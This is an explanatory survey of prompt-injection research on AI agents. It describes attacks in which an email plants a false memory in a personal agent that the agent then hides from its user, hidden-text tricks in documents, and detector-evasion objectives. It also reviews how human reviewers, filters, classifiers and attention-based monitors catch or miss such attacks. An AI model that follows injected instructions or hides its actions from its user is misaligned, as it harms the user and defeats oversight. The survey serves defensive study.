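In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured concealment on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using personal agents that keep notes about their user between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, stores its notes in text files that it can edit, and loads the most important ones at the start of every session. If an injected email gets the agent to save a false note, the note can affect its answers long after the email has left the context.

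In a foreground run, the user sends one of these agents a message and gets a reply. In a background run, a scheduler starts the agent, for example to check the inbox every hour, and the software notifies the user only if some condition is met, such as the arrival of an urgent email. A background run may therefore send no message even when the product is working normally. If an attack happens during such a run, the user gets no final response that could reveal it.

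Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, WhisperBench, to follow such an attack from the email to its later effect. Each case has an inbox of ordinary emails plus one from the attacker, a false memory that the attacker wants to plant, and a question for a later session. The 108 cases cover risks to health, money, security, the accuracy of information and the user's daily work. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a case where the false memory is that the user's daily limit on Zelle, an American payment service, has risen to $10,000.

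An attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, does not reveal this in its visible response, and behaves differently because of the memory in a new session, where the original email is no longer in the context. Someone who examined only that later session would find a harmful answer based on what looks like one of the agent's own notes. To find the cause, they would have to trace the note back to the run that created it.

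The researchers also built MemGhost, which generates the attack emails, and tested it on 56 cases they had kept out of its training. The full attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Hacker News, these figures come from background runs, and success was generally lower in foreground runs, where the user sees a reply.

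Zhang and colleagues chose their cases in a way that makes the later effect more likely. They placed each of 200 candidate false memories directly in OpenClaw's files, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behavior. The 87.5% therefore measures how often an email could plant and hide a memory that already worked on that agent and model, not how often an arbitrary false memory would do harm.

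The defenses the researchers tried did not stop the attack. The Hacker News reports that an input filter missed more than nine in ten of the emails, and that a model specially trained to resist such instructions still followed them about half the time. In another test, the user asked the agent what it had checked and done, and on one model the attack still stayed hidden about a quarter of the time. Asking is therefore worthwhile, but a reassuring reply does not rule out an attack.

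OpenClaw's developers objected to the setup. Their security guidance recommends having a separate agent, with no access to memory or files, read untrusted email and pass only a summary to the main agent. The paper did not test this arrangement. It also left out Claude Opus 4.6 because of the cost.

The published experiments used invented users and began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test whether a spam filter would have stopped it. In July 2026, the paper's first author, Yechao Zhang, told The Hacker News that the team had since sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts. Some went to spam, but in more than half of cases the agent still saved the false memory without telling the user. The team had not yet published that test, which covered only whether the agent saved the memory, not how the memory affected a later session.

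## Can a person catch it by reviewing drafts and approving actions?

In many products, a person reviews the model's drafts or actions before they take effect. In the supplier example, the employee could read the reply before it goes out, approve the call that sends the invoice, or read the trace afterward. Each kind of review gives the employee different evidence.

| Review | What the reviewer has | What would reveal an injection |
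|---|---|---|
| Reading a draft | The text or code, and sometimes its sources | A statement that conflicts with something the reviewer knows or looks up |
| Approving an action | One proposed tool call, with some of its details and perhaps the model's reason for it | A recipient, amount or file that the user's request does not explain |
| Inspecting a trace | Every step that the software recorded | A step that serves no part of the request, possibly among hundreds of others |

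The employee can't detect the invoice theft by reading the draft, because the reply about delivery dates is accurate. If the injected text had put the wrong bank details in the reply, the employee could notice only by comparing them with another source. An approval prompt would reveal the theft if it appeared before the email was sent and showed the outside address. The trace contains both the call that sent the invoice and the email that caused that call, but by the time an employee opens it after the run, the invoice has already been sent.

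Most of the experiments on human review measure how well people catch an agent's ordinary mistakes, not injections.

### Code that looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools, followed by an experiment with 36 programmers. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the tool had been right several times in a row. Some did this on purpose, while others realized it only when something went visibly wrong. One user, for example, realized it when the assistant cited an article that did not exist.

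In the experiment, each participant used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not catch. In the last two, it had a visible defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had the full list of requirements and could read, edit and run the code. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

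Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In four more, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on the choice of defects.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether the defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where it did, participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect.

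Programming experience did help. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. These groups were small, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 of those what they did was too general to help, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. One task required a program that adds up customers' charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, unlike one with a canceled charge. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

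The experiment shows that people respond to a failure that software flags, which is easier than noticing one themselves. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, and the comment described what was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people detect visible defects.

The extra care may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible one, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

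The defects in the study were bugs, not injections, so its results apply to injections only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an attacker has altered a draft or code. Even then, every bug in the experiment broke a requirement that participants had in writing, while an attacker can choose an error that no written requirement rules out. Asking the agent to check its own work is also a weaker test after an injection, because the attacker's text is usually still in its context. The 39% figure doesn't apply to actions that leave no sign in the draft, such as the theft of the invoice.

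### Reading the trace

A trace contains the evidence that a draft lacks, but the reader has to find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses websites and lists its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and watched or reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

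The second study used finished runs. Participants had one of three summaries to help them judge whether an answer was correct, and could also open the full trace.

| Summary of the run | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

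Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference in detection rates. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest detection rate.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Their accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence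 was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checkmarks may have added to this false confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green checkmark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A summary of a hijacked run would have the same weakness if it relied on what the hijacked model wrote. The reasoning text in a trace can also mislead, since some attacks in the Gray Swan competition were required to make the agent give a false reason for its action.

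But some injections might be easier to find in a trace than these errors were. A reader has to look up the real ticket price to know that the one in the trace is wrong. An email to a stranger is an extra step, which a reader can question without knowing any correct answer. The reader would still have to reach that step, and participants in all three studies found the traces too long. None of the studies included an injected action, so we don't know how often people would notice one.

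### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised an agent while it worked. Dark patterns are designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Like an injection, a dark pattern is something another party puts on the page to change what happens there, but it contains no instruction to a model.

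The researchers built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, and could pause the video or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

According to the paper's table of results, people supervising Operator avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. This differs from the paper's statement that supervision helped in 14 tasks. The biggest gain was on the preselected setting, which 33% of people working alone avoided, compared with 80% of those supervising Operator. On a site that falsely implied that visitors had to register, the share who avoided the dark pattern was lower with supervision, at 25% compared with 40%.

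This comparison does not separate the supervisor's contribution from the agent's. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising Operator avoided those five 25% to 82% of the time, and the other 11 more than 90% of the time. Supervision was thus least reliable on the sites where Operator needed a person to decide. People working alone also found those five dark patterns the hardest.

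Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was doing. Several examined the product Operator selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

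### Approving one action after another

An approval prompt comes before the action, so a user who notices the problem can still prevent the damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

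A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests. To measure how well people review, someone has to show them requests they should reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous actions when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

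Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most such prompts with an automated review, which caught far more of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The commands were not injections, but an injected command would appear in the same kind of prompt and could look less dangerous.

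Many actions run without a request for approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched approvals off or set the software to run shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

When an approval prompt does appear, it typically shows the command but not the web page or email that led the agent to propose it, so the user has to judge from the command alone whether it serves the task. An attacker may also be able to influence the text the user reads before approving. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines this risk in simulated conversations.

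The closest thing to a direct test of injections on human reviewers involved only three people. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, studied injected actions that look like ordinary steps in the user's task, such as installing a software package. The agents could ask the user before continuing. A language model playing an inexperienced user approved between 54.5% and 83.3% of the requests, depending on the agent and the website. To check that this was realistic, the researchers showed the same requests to three people without expertise, who approved 68.5%, 74.3% and 77.1% of them.

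In all eight comparisons, the agents followed the injected instruction more often when they could consult the simulated user, by 7.8 percentage points on average. An approval may have removed doubts that would otherwise have stopped them. However, the researchers chose actions that seem harmless, and three people are too few for a reliable approval rate. The results also don't include an approval rate for harmless requests, which would show whether the three people could tell those from injected ones.

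### A warning after the fact

Some products tell the user about a suspicious instruction instead of asking for approval. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by security researchers at Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. In one test, Manus noticed a hidden instruction in an email and said so in its response. In a later test, it ran code from an email and warned the user only afterward.

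The code was a harmless demonstration, and Salt Labs says the flaw can no longer be exploited. After a late warning, the owner can still change passwords or disconnect the agent, but cannot take back a document the agent has already sent. A test of whether a product warns its users should therefore also record whether the warning came before or after the action.

### Where approval works better

The same users who accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task, so they do not approve everything by reflex. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read. The rejections show that users pay attention to plans, but many probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so they do not establish that users would catch an attack in a plan.

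Tang and colleagues saw similar behavior. When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action before confirming it. They were willing to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. They also noticed some results that plainly differed from what they had asked for. When one of the mock shops added an extra item to the cart, 70% of the people working alone corrected it.

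These findings suggest that approval works best for actions that are rare, have serious consequences and are easy to understand. If the action is a change to a supplier's payment details, for example, the approval prompt could show the old and new account numbers side by side, with an instruction to call the supplier on a number from the company's own records. The employee could then discover that the supplier had never changed its bank, even without suspecting an injection or knowing what one is.

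Such a prompt supplies the comparison that participants in the coding experiment often failed to make. It works only if ordinary software takes the account numbers from the payment system and the proposed call, because if the model writes the prompt, the injected text could affect its contents. No study described here tested people on changed payment details, so the case for this kind of prompt is inferred from related results.

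Zhang and colleagues, who found many approvals of harmless-looking actions, also expect users to recognize and refuse conspicuous ones, such as transferring funds or deleting a database. That may be too optimistic, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But they saw it among a long series of routine prompts, and a command line is harder to read than a bank transfer. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

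Fewer approval prompts would leave more of the agent's actions unreviewed. An attacker who wants a document rather than a payment might need the agent only to run a search and send an email, which an office assistant does many times a day.

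## Can the injected text be caught before the model reads it?

If software removes the injected text before the model receives it, the attacker can't falsify the summary, alter the draft or trigger a tool call. In the supplier example, the software would run before the email enters the context, so it could examine only the email and, in some designs, the user's request.

### Passing on only what a person would see

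The software can delete text the employee would not see in the mail program, such as HTML comments, text of size zero and white text on a white background. The employee and the model then read the same email. But deletion rules cover only the hiding methods their programmers thought of. One method in PDFs uses a font that draws every letter as a blank, so the text is invisible even though its size and color are normal.

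*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that needs no such list, because it compares the text in a file with an image of the page. The tool first looks for passages similar in meaning to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, many of them about peer review or hiring. When it finds one, it renders that part of the page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of words back into text. Words in the file that are missing from the image are probably invisible. If they belong to the suspicious passage, the tool raises an alarm.

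PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to test nine hiding methods, including the blank font. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly resumes and manuscripts. Murray had found most of these by searching Google for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the tool would catch hidden text that is worded differently. For example, the request for an invoice in the supplier's email resembles none of the ten phrases on the list.

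To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all because of OCR errors, for a false positive rate of 0.09%. The organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

An operator could go further and give the model only the OCR text. That would remove hidden text whatever its wording, but OCR errors, such as a misread digit in an invoice, could also do harm. Speed is another obstacle, since PhantomLint took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. A journal could accept that delay for submissions, but it would be too long for an assistant that opens dozens of emails.

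The comparison also has to use the same text the model will receive. Murray found that ChatGPT could read some hidden PDF text that a common extraction program leaves out. A check built on that program would pass the file as clean.

This check is designed to pass text that a person can see. Murray's paper quotes several hidden prompts in visible text, and a tool that flagged every such phrase would flag the paper too. A visible instruction deep in a long email would therefore get through, and catching it would require examining the words themselves.

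### Classifiers

A text classifier trained on labeled examples of harmless and injected text scores each passage, and the software withholds any passage that scores above a threshold. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and ProtectAI's detector are small language models adapted to this task. PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a small chat model, so an operator can run it on every email.

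Classifiers are best at catching attacks that resemble their training examples. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that these classifiers rely on the wording of known attacks, such as the word "ignore". Such a classifier can flag a harmless email that contains the word and miss an attack that avoids it.

PromptGuard has wrongly flagged most clean text in one study and missed most injected text in another. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PromptGuard 2 on 991 injected and 2,707 harmless texts of the kinds a web-browsing agent encounters. It caught only 9% of the injected texts and flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. The two studies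 used different texts, so the change of version may not explain the whole difference.

The classifiers in WAInjectBench would still have performed poorly with a different threshold. The detectors with an adjustable threshold had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers trained one classifier on half of the injected comments from a single attack, it caught 90% of the other half but nothing from any other attack.

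### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as the alarm. It has four steps:

1. The software makes up a random string, called the secret key.
2. It writes an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the email after this instruction and sends both to a separate detection model.
4. If the key is missing from the model's output, the software flags the email.

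The detection model should repeat the key after reading a clean email. If the email contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instruction and omit the key, which reveals the attack. The detection model needs no tools, so an attacker gains little by hijacking it.

An ordinary model is an unreliable detector because it may resist an injection that would hijack the assistant, or fail to repeat the key for some other reason. Liu and colleagues therefore built DataSentinel by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. They alternate between two steps. First, they run an automated attack to find text that hijacks the assistant's model while the detection model still repeats the key. Then they adjust the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key when it reads such text.

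Let L(output | text) measure how unlikely a model is to produce a given output after a given text. The automated attack tries to minimize

L(key | injected text) + α · L(attacker's answer | injected text),

where the first term is measured on the detection model and the second on the assistant's model. The training step then changes the detection model to minimize

β · L(key | clean text) − L(key | injected text).

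The first part of this formula favors a model that repeats the key after clean text, and the second favors one that fails to repeat it after injected text. The researchers set both weights, α and β, to 1. Three rounds of training took about three hours on one graphics card and cost about $0.90.

Tests of DataSentinel covered seven ordinary language tasks, such as summarizing and spam detection. Plain known-answer detection wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, while DataSentinel flagged at most 1%. Against the most effective automated attack, the plain method missed up to 21% of injections, depending on the task, while DataSentinel missed at most 1%. The extra query increased the assistant's processing time by about a tenth.

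DataSentinel was also effective against attackers who knew how it worked, with one exception. It missed at most 6% of their injections on six of the tasks, but 87% when both the user and the attacker wanted the model to judge the tone of a text. In that case the attacker can change the answer by adding words to the text, without giving the model a new task. An attacker who wants a false amount in a summary may not need an instruction either, because a false sentence in an email could be enough.

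### Attacks that give no instruction

Liu and colleagues had two people label each of the 991 injected texts in WAInjectBench by whether it contained an explicit instruction, and 390 did not. For example, some versions of one attack add an element to a web page that leads the agent to enter the user's personal details without ever telling it to. The table shows the share of each kind of text that three detectors caught. The last column is for GPT-4o, which was asked to judge whether the text contained a malicious instruction.

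| Injected text | Number | PromptGuard 2 | DataSentinel | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page elements that collect personal data, with an instruction | 62 | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| The same kind of element, without an instruction | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image captions with an instruction | 94 | 13% | 10% | 40% |
| Image captions without an instruction | 204 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% |
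| Comments and issue reports | 84 | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 0% | 39% | 55% |
| Other web page text | 114 | 0% | 86% | 96% |

Plain known-answer detection caught nothing. Five text detectors combined flagged only 17 of the 390 texts without an instruction, even when an alarm from any one detector counted. The study examined each text on its own and did not check whether it would have hijacked an agent, so some of the 390 might have failed to hijack one anyway.

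The pop-ups did contain instructions, but the researchers think the surrounding text obscured them. When GPT-4o received a screenshot of the page instead of its text, it caught 75% of the pop-ups and flagged only 0.3% of harmless screenshots. Screenshots did not help against attacks that change an image in ways a person cannot see, of which GPT-4o caught at most 3%.

The researchers also rewrote the injected comments by hand to remove the instructions while keeping the attacker's aim. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. In the main results, the detection rate for the original comments is 61%, which would make the fall smaller but still large. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might judge such texts better.

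### Instructions that belong to the task

Text can be an attack without containing an instruction, and instructions are often harmless. The supplier's email might ask the employee to confirm the new delivery date by Friday, which the employee may want to do. Even the request for a copy of the latest invoice could be genuine if the supplier were sorting out a late payment. Whether text is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, as well as on its wording.

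Most tests of input detectors leave this difficulty out, because their harmless texts contain few instructions. A detector can then score well by flagging every instruction it finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark where that strategy fails. It has 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. To complete any of them, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The researchers combined these tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 test cases. With GPT-4o as the agent, three classifiers had these results:

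| Classifier | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |

With ProtectAI's detector in place, almost no attack succeeded, but the agent could no longer do its job. Three other models did no better with the detector, each completing at most one of the 60 tasks even when there was no attack. PromptGuard 2 let the agent work when there was no attack, but it also let through most of the attacks that succeeded without it.

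Li and colleagues ran the main comparison on older models because they suspect that developers have trained newer ones on the standard attack wording used in the test, so the attack success rates may be out of date. The filter should still reduce the number of tasks that newer models complete, since no model can follow a helpful instruction that the filter has withheld.

Catching an injection can also disrupt the task. When PromptGuard 2 detected one, the software discarded the whole tool result, including information the task needed, so the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could therefore plant text that sets off the filter, without hijacking the model.

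The alternative is to remove only the injected words. Zhong and colleagues propose a tool called Rennervate, which estimates whether each token belongs to an injected instruction. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each token as it processes others. The tool averages each token's score with those of its neighbors, so that one odd word has little effect, and deletes the tokens that still look suspicious. It reports an attack only if enough suspicious tokens are consecutive.

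In the supplier example, the news about the late delivery would still reach the model. The researchers report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defenses in their tests. But its mistakes could be hard to notice. If it deleted the supplier's genuine request to confirm the date, the summary would omit it and the employee might never learn of the request.

### Comparing the text with the user's request

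*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to separate harmful instructions from helpful ones by comparing the source with the user's request. It sorts text into three classes: misaligned instructions, which are meant to override the user's task; aligned instructions, which fit the task; and text with no relevant instruction. For example, if a user asks a shopping assistant for discounts on shoes, a request for other customers' wish lists is misaligned, advice to enter a coupon code at checkout is aligned, and a list of coupons contains no instruction.

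AlignSentinel also uses attention. A language model processes the request and the source together, and the detector records how strongly each token of the source attends to each token of the request. For each pair of tokens, it records one weight from every attention head (a unit that computes its own set of weights) in every layer. In the more accurate of two versions, a small neural network converts each pair's weights into features, averages the features over all pairs and calculates a probability for each class. A model has to process the text first, but the software can act on the result before the assistant answers or calls a tool.

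Existing benchmarks contained few aligned instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4o write new data. It covers eight fields, such as coding, shopping and messaging, with ten imaginary agents in each. For indirect injection, every agent has about 200 tool results with misaligned instructions, 100 with aligned instructions and 100 with no instructions. The researchers trained the detector on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the eight fields. Detectors that needed an underlying model used Qwen3-8B.

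| Detector | False positive rate | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 70–100% |
| DataSentinel | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| Attention Tracker | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| Ordinary classifier trained on the same data | 0–3% | 0–17% |
| AlignSentinel | 0% | 0–1% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly higher average error rates for AlignSentinel, with a false positive rate of 1% and 2% of attacks missed. These rates are still very low, but the ordinary classifier's results cast doubt on how hard the test was. Although that classifier received only the tool result, without the user's request, it made no errors in four of the eight fields. On average, it missed about 5% of attacks and flagged under 1% of harmless texts.

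The misaligned instructions in this data must therefore be fairly easy to recognize without knowing what the user wanted. A harder test would pair the same sentence, such as the request for a copy of an invoice, with different user tasks, so that it is harmless in one case and an attack in another.

Jia and colleagues also tested AlignSentinel on outside data. On one benchmark of ordinary language tasks, the better version flagged up to 6% of harmless texts and missed up to 5% of attacks, depending on the underlying model. The simpler version flagged up to 15% of harmless texts. The researchers then optimized the injected text to evade the simpler version, which missed 5% to 8% of these attacks, up from none. But the optimization also weakened the attacks. Without any defense, they succeeded 17% to 20% of the time, compared with 41% to 49% before.

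### One million messages

The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives a million messages, 100 of which contain injected text, and that a detector catches 95% of those 100.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Injected messages flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Injected messages missed | 5 | 5 |
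| Harmless messages flagged | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

At the higher false-alarm rate, a company that blocked every flagged message would lose 9,999 legitimate ones. At the lower rate, about half the alarms would be real, and one person could review them all. PhantomLint's measured rate of 0.09% would produce about 920 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in eleven would be real.

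The five missed messages also matter, because an attacker can try again. If each new wording had an independent 95% chance of being caught, an attacker who tried 14 wordings would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the detector.

Published false positive rates can also be too low for a whole page or email, because some studies calculate them for short pieces of text. In WAInjectBench, the five combined detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. The 806 pieces came from 120 web pages, or about 6.7 per page. If errors on different pieces are independent, Liu and colleagues estimate that the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is

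1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard even to measure. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 700 clean texts, where even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of 0.4%, or about 4,000 false alarms in a million messages.

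## Can the model's internal activity show that it has been hijacked?

A filter that reads the supplier's email can at best show that the email contains injected text. Whether the assistant will follow that text depends on the model. As a model processes its context, it computes millions of internal numbers, and some of them may differ when it is about to follow an outside instruction. Software that reads these numbers before the model writes anything could stop the run and keep the invoice from leaving the company.

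### Activations and attention

A language model processes its context in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation or hidden state. In the two models that Gupta and Tembey tested, the list has 2,048 numbers in one and 2,816 in the other. Each layer updates a token's list with information from earlier tokens, so the activation of the last token before the reply can reflect the whole context, including an instruction hidden in an email.

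Attention weights control this flow of information. For each token, an attention head's weights add up to 1, so a head that gives most of its weight to the user's request mostly passes on information from it. Software can add up the weight that the last token gives to each part of the context.

### A linear probe

A linear probe converts an activation into a probability. Building and using one takes four steps:

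1. Researchers run the model on many contexts and label each one, for example by whether it contains injected text.
2. They record the activation at one layer and one position, often the last token before the reply.
3. Training software assigns a weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for contexts with injected text and low for the others.
4. For a new context, the detector calculates the same sum and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

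If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

z = w · h + b, and probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%.

The labels determine what the probe measures. If the researchers label contexts by whether the attack succeeded, the same activations produce a different detector.

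### An attention score

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a "distraction effect", in which some attention heads shift their weight from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. The shift was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

Most heads do not show the effect clearly. To find those that do, the researchers gave each model 30 random sentences, once unchanged and once with a simple injection attached. They kept a head only if its attention to the original instruction fell by much more than it normally varied between sentences. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about 0.3% of the heads passed this test. Using only these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one dataset, compared with 0.821 using all heads.

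In the form that Gupta and Tembey used, the score for each head is

focus = attention to the user's request ÷ (attention to the request + attention to the outside material).

The detector's attack score is 1 minus the average focus of the chosen heads. If each of these heads gives the request a weight of 0.3 and the email 0.1, the average focus is 0.75 and the score is 0.25. If the weights are swapped, the focus falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 0.75.

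Hung and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on five models of up to nine billion parameters. Each test prompt was short, with one instruction, one piece of text and no tools.

### Present, recognized or obeyed

A detector might track whether an injection is present in the context, whether the model has recognized it, or whether the model is obeying it. Recognition here means that the model's internal activity or written reasoning identifies the text as an attack. In the supplier example, the model could recognize the request for an invoice as suspicious and refuse, recognize it and send the invoice anyway, or send the invoice without any sign of recognition.

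Gupta and Tembey's test of Attention Tracker, mentioned earlier, was part of a comparison of five methods. The two researchers, who work for the security company Operant AI, used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which anyone can download and run. Every prompt had a task and a piece of outside content in the same layout, so the methods could not use the layout to identify attacks.

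A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged whether each response did what the attacker wanted. Qwen obeyed 800 attacks and Gemma 569. The researchers did not use these judgments to train or adjust the detectors. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
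|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | A linear probe's estimate that the context contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Words such as "fraud" or "injection" that the activations point to | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the outside content instead of the task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | How closely the outside content resembles a system message in the activations | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
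| Exposure probe | A linear probe's estimate that an agent's latest tool result contains an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield both scored about 0.79 over all attacks on Qwen, although Attention Tracker was much better on the attacks that worked and PIShield was much better on those that failed.

Gupta and Tembey explain the reversal by what each method measures. PIShield learns from examples to separate injected contexts from clean ones. A blatant injection gives it a strong signal but is also easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one gives a weaker signal and may influence the response more. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside content as it begins its reply, and a model has to draw on an injected instruction to follow it.

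This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and type. To get more successes, the researchers had rewritten some failed attacks by adding a passage presenting the injected text as authoritative. The rewritten attacks make up 41% of the successes on Gemma, so a detector could score well there partly by responding to the added passage. They make up only 7% of the successes on Qwen, where the reversal is just as clear for Attention Tracker and larger for PIShield.

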